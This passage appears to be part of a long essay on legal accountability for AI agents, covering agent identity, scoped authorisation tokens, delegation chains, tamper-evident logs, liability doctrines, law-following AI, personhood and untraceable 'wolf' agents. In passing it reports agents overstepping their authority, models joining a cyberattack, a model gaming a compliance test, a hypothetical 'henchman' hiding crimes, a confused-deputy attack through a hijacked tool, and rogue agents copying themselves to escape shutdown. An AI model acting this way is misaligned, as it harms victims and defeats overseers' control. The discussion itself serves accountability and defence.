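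According to *Binding Agent ID* (2025), if an agent's acts can't be traced to a responsible person, people must either confirm every step it takes, which reduces it to a tool, or accept the risk of abuse. Government security agencies also want agents to have their own identities. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends giving each agent its own keys or certificates, keeping a trusted register of agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it.

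That is practical within one organisation, which controls both the agents and the register. Fisher and Galluzzo consider consumer agents harder, because a shop has little or no control over the identity of its customers' agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is in the early stages of looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user's identity.

### A signed grant of limited authority

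An identifier shows whose agent made a request, but not what the owner allowed it to do. OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites already use, can supply that information without the agent seeing a password.

Suppose a woman wants an agent to book her a flight. The agent's software sends her to the airline's website, where she logs in herself and sees what the agent is asking permission to do. If she agrees, the airline issues a token, a piece of data that might let the agent spend up to $500 on flights until Friday. The agent presents the token with each request, and she can cancel the token at any time. The airline can record that her agent acted with her permission. If she had given the agent her password instead, it would have looked as if she had acted herself.

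Ordinary tokens often give broad permissions, such as managing all of a customer's bookings. NIST's post points to newer standards, including Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much finer limits. Another requires the agent to prove that it holds a particular key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

A spending limit would have stopped the agent that committed its user to a $31,000 sponsorship in Davos, if the organisers had checked it. In Melbourne, a token could have limited the agent to Bird's own reservations, if the booking software had enforced that limit. Bird could also have used the token as evidence that he had never authorised the cancellation. If the token had been broad enough to allow the cancellation, the displaced customer could have used it as evidence that Bird had authorised it.

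A user's grant of permission can't show whether the user wanted a particular act within its limits. An agent with permission to spend $500 might buy a $480 ticket when a $200 one was available.

### Authority that can only shrink

An agent may pass part of its job to a second agent, which may use a third. The sequence from the person through these agents and their tools is called a delegation chain. A safe rule is that no person or agent in the chain can pass on more authority than they received.

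Suppose the same traveller lets a travel agent program spend up to $800 on flights and hotels until Friday. The program lets a hotel-booking agent spend up to $300, on hotels only, until Thursday. That agent authorises a payment agent to make one payment of $280 to a named hotel. Each agent that passes on authority signs a new grant and attaches the earlier ones. Before releasing the money, the payment service checks the chain of grants, starting with the traveller's, and rejects the request if any grant is broader than the one before it. If the service also checks the hotel's name, a criminal who took over the payment agent could not send the money to anyone else.

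The signatures also show who passed on which authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations forbid agents to change their own privileges, and let them delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and is recorded. Fisher and Galluzzo mention Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that it narrows at each step. This would require every company in the chain to support a compatible system.

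Narrow grants don't prevent what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a program with more authority into acting for them. The agencies' guidance gives the example of an agent that handles a company's purchasing and has broad access to its finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests. They lead investigators to the company, which may have been careless, but not to the attacker.

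### Logs that show tampering

A log is more useful as evidence if its owner can't edit it unnoticed after an accident. One way to reveal edits is to use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint.

1. The harness records the first action and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It includes that fingerprint in the second entry, and then calculates the second entry's fingerprint.
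3. It continues in the same way, so each entry depends on all the earlier ones.

If someone later changes the third entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from that point on, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent one. The outsider doesn't need to see the log.

This shows that nobody has altered the entries since the outsider received the fingerprint, but not that they were true or complete when the harness wrote them. The agencies therefore recommend that agents be unable to write to their own logs, and that a person review any request to delete a log. They also warn that agents produce such large and repetitive logs that it is hard to find anything useful in them.

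### Approval before an irreversible act

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. They add that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could exempt its own actions.

To make an act traceable, the harness should record the exact request, who approved it and when. This record is good evidence of who allowed the act but weak evidence that they understood it, because people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Fisher and Galluzzo mention one remedy, a "flight plan" that covers a series of actions and that the user approves once.

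#### Evidence in place of approval

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (June 2026), Salfeld-Nebgen proposed that high-risk acts should depend on independent evidence, as a doctor's prescription for a controlled drug does. The prescription requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, but nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning. Likewise, an agent would be able to plan freely but couldn't carry out a designated action by itself.

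1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A program called the governance hub gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent services called oracles. Each one checks a single condition and signs its answer, together with the request's number and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses unless the rule is satisfied.
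4. If the rule is satisfied, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a token for that action alone. It adds the decision to a tamper-evident log.

In one example, an agent tries to release new software. The rule requires that the software pass its tests, that the tests cover at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approve, and that all reviewers' comments and serious security flaws be resolved. The agent can't forge the evidence because it doesn't have the oracles' private keys. It also can't reuse last week's evidence, because that would have the wrong number.

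The hub can confirm that an oracle signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. An agent could also request a properly documented act for a bad reason, or split a harmful plan into steps that each pass. And the design covers only actions that somebody has already classed as high-risk. Few people would have put cancelling a gym reservation in that class, and if they had, the obvious oracle would have been the booking system, which had failed to make that check.

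Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof-of-concept program and worked through the software example and another on prescribing. No one has measured how many harmful acts the design would stop or how much it would delay useful ones, so the design is plausible, but there is no evidence that it works in practice.

### What NIST has done so far

NIST has so far mostly asked questions. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. It asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue and revoke keys. It also sought comments on auditing and non-repudiation. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions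 plans for a demonstration project.

NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and lists resources. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) As of 6 December 2026, NIST was still gathering comments and had not published a draft description of the project. A finished standard that a court could use to measure reasonable care probably won't be ready soon.

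Companies already agree on the main measures. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security. It reports wide support for unique credentials that others can verify, limited permissions, and revocation fast enough to keep up with software. Some respondents would profit from such measures. Okta sells identity software, for example, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on them. But the security agencies, which have nothing to sell, recommend much the same measures.

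### When the chain gets long

Even good records may not be enough when many agents share a task. Suppose the companies involved properly record each handoff with a probability of 95%, and failures are independent. An investigator can reconstruct the whole chain only if every handoff was properly recorded. The probability of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for five handoffs, and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, for twenty.

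If only one record is kept of each handoff, the companies would have to record about 99.7% of handoffs to reconstruct a twenty-step chain 95% of the time. It may be easier for both the sender and the receiver to keep a record. If each fails 5% of the time, independently, both fail only 0.25% of the time.

| Handoffs | One party keeps a record | Both parties keep a record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99% |
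| 20 | 36% | 95% |

In practice, logging failures are rarely independent. One company may log nothing, so the records of every handoff it handles are missing, and an attacker will try to erase the entries that matter most. But an injured person rarely needs the whole chain. If two particular records would show who started the task and which agent did the harm, the chance of having both is about 90%, however long the chain is.

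#### The case for compulsory records

Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that legislators should require such records before serious harm occurs. A coordinating agent can now divide up a task and choose specialist agents from other companies while it runs, without any person choosing the combination. Most thinking about liability, however, assumes one agent with a known developer. If harm comes from how three companies' agents interacted, Srinivasan expects difficulties with three legal doctrines.

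The rule on component parts in product liability assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. Vicarious liability requires that someone authorised the agent to act. The rules for dividing blame among several wrongdoers are hard to apply if nobody recorded what passed between the agents.

The last difficulty is the most serious. The first two are less serious because whoever put the coordinating agent to work chose to let it recruit others. A builder who lets a foreman hire subcontractors can't escape all responsibility by pointing out that the foreman picked them. Srinivasan also objects that California's AB 316 doesn't specify which of three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but all three could lose it, as Anthropic, OpenClaw and Bird could in the heart patient's case.

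Srinivasan makes three proposals. Every handoff between agents should produce a record of which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. A standard form of identity should link every agent to its developer. And legislators should say how developers share liability, possibly by presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer can prove otherwise.

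That presumption could achieve much of what the other two proposals aim for. A developer that must pay unless it can show what went wrong has a strong reason to keep records and to refuse to work with agents that don't. The presumption would also help a victim whose evidence had disappeared. But liability could fall on small developers whose agents coordinate much larger companies' products, and who can't make those companies share their logs.

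Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a similar record. It would run from the original data to the effects of the act, with one entry for each handoff. This goes further than Srinivasan's proposal. The wider record is useful because the information an agent read can matter as much as the instructions it received. If an agent paid a criminal because of a false invoice, for example, a log of its instructions alone wouldn't show why.

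### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

Srinivasan assumes that better records would let courts assign responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, April 2026) argues that in some systems no records could be enough for that.

They model people and AI agents who influence one another, and focus on feedback loops that include both. In a hospital, for instance, one AI system might diagnose a patient and a second might recommend treatment. A doctor then reviews the recommendation and sends new information back to the first system.

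One proposal gives each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent takes an action its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two gives its compound autonomy, so an agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

They then divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which must meet four conditions.

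1. **Attributability:** only participants whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant must have more than a trivial share.
4. **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

Let *A* be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops, and *n* the number of participants in the smallest loop. According to the theorem, no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. If the smallest loop has three participants, the threshold is about 0.67.

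The main step is the claim that, for some outcomes, no participant can have foresight greater than 1 − *A*. By the second condition, no participant's share can exceed that figure, so *n* participants can together have at most *n*(1 − *A*). With three participants and *A* at 0.72, the total is at most 3 × 0.28, or 84%, which leaves at least 16% that belongs to nobody.

The result depends on further assumptions, including that the loop settles into a single stable state and that each agent's behaviour mixes following human wishes with acting on its own. It doesn't apply where people review an agent's work but the agent doesn't respond to their reactions in the same round of decisions. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found the threshold where they expected it. They acknowledge that this test checks whether the model is consistent, not whether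 it describes real agents.

#### Does the theorem hold, and does it fit the law?

The claim about foresight looks wrong as a general rule, because people can foresee what an agent is likely to do even if they can't explain or predict its reasoning. Suppose an agent with a compound autonomy of 0.9 deletes customers' files in 90% of its runs, for reasons nobody can follow. The formula would limit everyone's foresight to 10%, but anyone who knew the agent's record could foresee a deletion with 90% confidence.

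The law also understands foreseeability differently from the theorem. Blycha and colleagues point out that legal foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens, as in the case of the boy burned by a paraffin lamp. A low probability of harm doesn't limit a defendant's share of responsibility either. The company in the earlier invented example could foresee only a 1% chance of a $2 million loss, but a court that found it negligent could order it to pay the full amount. The theorem's second condition would limit the company's share of responsibility to at most 1%.

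The theorem also leaves out some of the most likely defendants, such as a company that built the agents or decided to switch them on, because it relies on outcomes that only participants in the loop can affect. Under the theorem, software can hold a share of responsibility even though it can't pay damages.

Courts don't need to divide responsibility in this way. Under strict, vicarious or joint liability, a defendant can be liable for more than it foresaw or was at fault for. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability as a precedent for the shared accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

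At most, the theorem shows that some harm would go unassigned if each participant's share of responsibility were limited to what they could foresee. It doesn't show that nobody can answer for a system of many agents, and the unassigned harm is a reason to make one party answerable in advance. The paper's discussion of feedback loops is still useful, because it is harder to tell who caused what when a doctor and an AI system keep adjusting to each other.

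### The privacy objection

Tracing would be easiest if every agent had to identify its owner everywhere, but that would also expose a great deal about people's lives. People can now read a clinic's website or look for a divorce lawyer without giving their names. If an agent did this with its owner's identifier attached, websites could compare records and build a detailed profile of the owner. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses both this danger and the risk of concentrated power, since whoever runs the registers and logs would learn a lot about everyone else and might be able to shut people out.

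Measures that protect privacy can also destroy evidence. The right to delete an agent's records in the proposed AI AGENT Act might have this effect. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a research survey, lists other privacy measures, such as not recording what passes through a model and deleting logs after a set period.

One compromise would be to identify agents much as number plates identify cars. A passer-by can note a plate but can't normally look up the owner, while the police can. Similarly, an agent could show websites an identifier, and the registrar would reveal the owner's name only under a court order. Each website would see a different identifier, so websites couldn't easily combine their records. The registrar could still combine them, which would make it a target for thieves and for governments that wanted to watch their critics. Splitting the work among several registrars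 would limit the damage from any one of them.

Legislators could also require identification only when an agent acts, and let it read public pages anonymously. People already give their names for many of the actions that matter most, such as paying or changing a booking. Bird's login had already identified him to the gym, so marking the request as his agent's and stating what he had allowed it to do would have reduced his privacy very little.

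## Can the agent itself answer, and what if no one stands behind it?

Good records help an injured person only if they lead to someone who can pay. Air Canada tried to avoid paying by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a tribunal rejected the argument. Some scholars nevertheless want the law to deal with agents directly. People often confuse three different ways of doing this.

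- An agent could be a legal person, as a company is. It would own assets, make contracts and be open to lawsuits. If Andrew Bird's agent had owned $5,000, the gym could have claimed against that money.
- An agent could have legal duties without being a person. A court could find that it had broken the law, but it would own nothing, so someone else would have to pay.
- People could have a duty to design agents that obey the law. The agent would have no legal status, and its developer or deployer would be liable if it broke the law.

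### Law-Following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose giving AI agents legal duties and requiring people to design agents that meet those duties. They don't call for legal personhood. They focus on agents that can do anything a person can do on a computer as well as an expert, though they think a statute would probably need a less demanding definition. Their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and for core parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They leave open which other agents and laws to include.

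They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user. A henchman would obey many laws for practical reasons, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It might even hide its crimes from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent. Agents built only for loyalty would obey an order that a human officer might refuse. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to prevent this, because officials often have legal immunity.

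#### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "legal actor" for anything that can act in its own right and has legal duties. A legal person has rights as well. The law already separates rights from duties, since a baby has rights but almost no duties. Duties without rights are much rarer. The main historical example is slavery, which they reject as a model. They argue that an agent can have duties because it can read a law and adjust its behaviour. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

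Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this status to that of Spanish entities without legal personality. An estate that nobody has yet inherited, for example, can owe tax. Unlike an agent, though, the estate has property from which to pay it.

Giving agents duties could therefore make people pay more often. Employer liability doesn't currently fit software because a program has no duties to breach. If Bird's agent had a duty not to interfere with strangers' bookings, a court could find that it had breached that duty and make Bird pay, as an employer would for an employee's breach.

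Many crimes also require intent or knowledge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer these from outside evidence, as they do with people. For instance, an agent might count as knowing any information it received during its task. Legislators could also forbid agents to do certain things regardless of mental state, such as making false statements to get someone's property. That would be easier to apply, because a court would only need to establish what the agent did.

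#### Refusing an illegal order

Suppose a city official tells an agent to delete emails that a court has ordered the city to keep. An agent of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues describe might respond as follows.

1. It searches current statutes, cases and court orders for any that apply.
2. It compares the deletion with what they require.
3. It refuses, because the deletion is clearly illegal. In a doubtful case, it could consult a lawyer first.

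For high-stakes uses, O'Keefe and colleagues would require the deployer to show that an agent follows the law before getting permission to use it. They expected future agents to be able to find and interpret laws without programmers translating each one into code. That now looks easier than showing that an agent follows the law.

It is harder to guarantee that an agent will obey the law. In 2025 OpenAI's published rules already barred the models in its products from taking illegal actions, but GPT-5.6 Sol still took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking in the British institute's replays, although its answers often described such attacks as harmful. Hernandez Delgado accepts that giving agents duties without personhood could work but doubts that they would keep complying. An agent could also pass the test for a permit because it recognised that it was being tested.

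### Whose reading of the law?

Even a perfectly law-abiding agent would have trouble when the law is unclear. In 2026, two federal courts disagreed about whether using Perplexity's shopping agent on Amazon probably broke the law against hacking. A law-abiding agent would have had to decide that question before either court ruled.

O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risk, but they leave the question of how much to later research. The limit matters more at scale, because a person who does one thing with a 5% chance of being illegal will probably break no law, while an agent that does 1,000 such things a day will break the law about 50 times a day on average. But an agent that refused everything doubtful would be much less useful, and a company like Amazon could then easily keep rivals out by asserting that their agents were illegal.

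Laws can also conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues assume for simplicity that their scenarios fall entirely within American jurisdiction. But since 1996 an EU regulation has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. If those sanctions also apply to a company because of its American business, its agent can't obey both. The agent could refer the decision to a person, which is reasonable if such conflicts are rare. The problem is more serious in countries that punish peaceful criticism of the government. An agent that obeyed every local law there might have to report a dissident, so somebody must decide which laws it should ignore.

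By default, the developer would make many of these decisions. People who disagree with their lawyer can hire another, but a developer's reading of a disputed law would apply to all its customers at once, before any court had considered it. A cautious developer might block lawful acts to protect itself, while one that sells shopping agents would have a reason to consider such agents legal everywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer training on law to training on a company's own values because elected legislatures make the law. That is a good argument where the law is clear, but where it is unclear, the company's preferences could influence how it interprets the law.

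Letting the government decide would create a different danger. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote memos approving brutal interrogation methods. The department later withdrew the memos. If the government's AI agents had to accept such memos, a president could overcome their refusal by having a lawyer write one. It would be safer for developers to publish their readings of disputed laws, change them when courts rule, and leave unclear cases to a named person who is liable for the decision. For irreversible acts by government agents, that person could be a judge.

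### Giving an agent something to lose

Duties do little to restrain something that can't be punished. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) observes that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, imprison it or meaningfully fine it. Xu proposes that agents hold their own digital wallets and build a reputation score from past work, which they could pledge as collateral. An agent that broke an agreement would lose some of that reputation.

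Losing its reputation might deter an agent with a long record, but an agent that can freely create new identities can abandon a discredited one. The loss also doesn't compensate the victim. A cash deposit would be more useful. Suppose the gym's booking service required every agent to post $1,000. After the cancellation in Melbourne, it could have paid the displaced customer $20 from the deposit without anyone needing a lawyer. This only works if a computer can check the facts. A program can tell whether an agent cancelled someone else's booking, but a court would have to decide whether a cancelled scan had caused a heart attack, and $1,000 would cover very little of that harm.

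Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose something closer to personhood in *How to Count AIs*. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court. People would own it and AI systems would run it. Agents can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it hard to identify the one that did the harm. The A-corp is meant to solve this problem by linking the AI systems' acts to a human owner.

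They also expect A-corps to respond sensibly to the threat of being sued. AI systems would need an A-corp's resources to achieve their goals, so those in charge would share control only with systems that had the same goals. Over time, each A-corp would become a stable organisation with something to protect. This is plausible for agents running a long project, but less so for an agent with a single task, which might lose nothing if the company went bankrupt an hour after it finished.

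#### Who would the assets protect?

Giving an agent its own assets protects the people behind the agent if victims can claim nothing more. If an agent with $50,000 caused a $2 million loss, the victim would be $1.95 million short, and the developer would have limited its own liability at very little cost. In a somewhat similar arrangement under Roman law, a master could let an enslaved person trade with a separate fund, and in some cases creditors could claim only up to the fund's value.

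The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because manufacturers could use the idea to escape liability. In 2020 the Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Gervais and Nay (2026) also oppose treating agents as candidates for personhood and would attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable human principals. In their view, legal intent has always been partly a practical tool for assigning blame, so a court could hold people responsible for what an agent seemed to intend without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

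The objection is decisive against a pool that replaces people's liability, but not against one that adds to it. Drivers, for example, pay for insurance and can still be sued for more than the policy covers. An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so legislators would need to require the A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it could do.

#### States that rule out personhood

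At least three American states have rejected personhood for AI by statute. Idaho's 2022 law provides that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence or recognising it as a legal person.

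These laws prevent a court from treating an agent as a defendant with its own assets, which removes one way for people to avoid responsibility. They probably don't prohibit an A-corp, because the corporation would be the legal person and the AI would only run it. They also don't specify which person must pay when an agent does harm.

### The dog-law proposal

Keeping people liable doesn't help if nobody can find them or they no longer exist. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society have looked for an answer in medieval English animal law. They are Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School; Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor; and Joshua Joseph, the centre's chief AI scientist. The researchers sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable. The examples below come from Farrar (2026), *Who Is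 Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, and Weinstock's interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

| Class | Danger | Is anyone accountable? | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a share of workers' tips; Air Canada's chatbot | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
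| Pit bull | High | Yes | Systems that prioritise emergency patients, drive cars or serve the military | Closer regulation of the owner |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of people have altered; an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Mostly tolerate it |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet; a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents | In medieval England, elimination |

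The Charter of the Forest, issued by Henry III's government in 1217, offers a closer parallel than the table suggests. It required inspectors to check every three years that dogs in the royal forests had had three claws removed from a forefoot so that they couldn't chase deer. An owner whose dog still had its claws paid three shillings. This resembles limiting an agent's permissions and fining its owner for ignoring the limits. But the rule protected the king's deer, not people bitten by dogs, so it offers little guidance on compensation.

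#### Was the attack on Hugging Face the work of wolves?

OpenAI owned and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and California has sued the company, so Farrar seems wrong to present the break-in as one version of the wolf scenario. Fung (2026), in *AI dog collars*, objects that developers write these systems and could restrain them if they chose.

The confusion comes from using "domesticated" to mean both that people can control a system and that someone answers for it. A dog that has slipped its lead is out of control but still has an owner. If the law treated OpenAI's agents as ownerless, like wolves, the company could benefit from having lost control of them.

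Some agents that look like foxes may have owners too. Someone probably set up the agent that spread rumours about the programmer, even if nobody could identify that person. Systems are also classified one at a time, but Joseph points out in *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (Farrar, 2026) that swarms of fairly harmless agents may do serious damage together. For example, ten thousand fox-like agents that each booked and abandoned one hospital appointment could shut down a clinic.

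#### How could an agent have no owner?

Weinstock describes two ways an agent could end up with no one behind it. Agents might hand work down through thousands of layers until nobody can connect the last agent to a person. Or someone might start an agent and forget about it while it keeps running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents that keep running after their owners die.

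In the layered case, the person who started the work still exists, but the evidence linking them to it is missing. Better records could help, as could a presumption that whoever ran the first agent is responsible. A forgotten agent usually stops when its owner's payment card expires, and if the owner has died, their estate may be able to pay for harm it does before then. An agent would need its own income, prepaid computing or stolen computing to keep running with nobody behind it. This is possible, but most agents that appear to have no owner probably have one who is hard to find.

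### What would eliminating a wolf require?

Joseph told Farrar that shutting down a rogue agent requires tracing the harm to it, finding the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for that hardware, and having a way to force a shutdown. How hard this is depends on where the model runs.

If the agent uses a commercial model, the developer can stop it by closing the account. If it runs an open-weight model on a rented server, a court can order the hosting company to switch off the server, even if nobody knows who rented it. A server in another country may be beyond the court's reach. Joseph also mentions anonymous servers paid for with cryptocurrency, decentralised platforms and networks of hijacked computers.

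Police have some experience with hijacked computers. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had used a court order to remotely delete malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers had taken over. The fix was temporary, since a restart could leave a router open to infection again. Ordinary routers can't run a large language model, so an agent spread across them would still need powerful machines somewhere, and investigators could look for those.

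Finding one copy of an agent may not be enough, because it might copy itself in minutes. Even wolves, which reproduce far more slowly, survived in England for roughly two centuries after Edward I ordered their destruction in several counties in 1281. Deleting the underlying model everywhere would be impossible if its weights were open, and unfair to its lawful users, so "elimination" would have to mean stopping particular running copies and cutting off their money and credentials. Investigators should also save the logs and a disconnected copy of the agent, because a victim may need them to find an owner. Anyone whose lawful agent was stopped by mistake would need a quick way to appeal.

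#### Taming them instead

Weinstock would rather bring wolves under human rules. A bank's website could refuse any agent without a digital "collar" that identifies its owner, and a shop could let an agent without one browse but not buy. *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), an abstract by Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues on Legal Theory Blog, proposes that an agent with no identifiable owner could incorporate, but would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues think wild agents might choose to incorporate to get access, as wolves supposedly tamed themselves by staying near villages for food.

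The incentive works only if most websites turn away agents without collars and those agents can't get in another way. But an agent with a stolen password can pass as a person, so the rule would mainly keep out agents that don't cheat. An insurer would also want the power to inspect an ownerless agent and switch it off, and an agent under that power would no longer be ownerless in practice.

Fung objects that a collar may be useless once the harm is devastating. A collar could still show the victim whom to sue, but the victim of a wolf, an agent whose owner cannot be traced, would have nobody to sue. Britain already has a remedy for a similar problem on the roads. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A levy on model developers and cloud companies could do the same for victims of untraceable agents, and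 would give those companies a reason to help find the owners.
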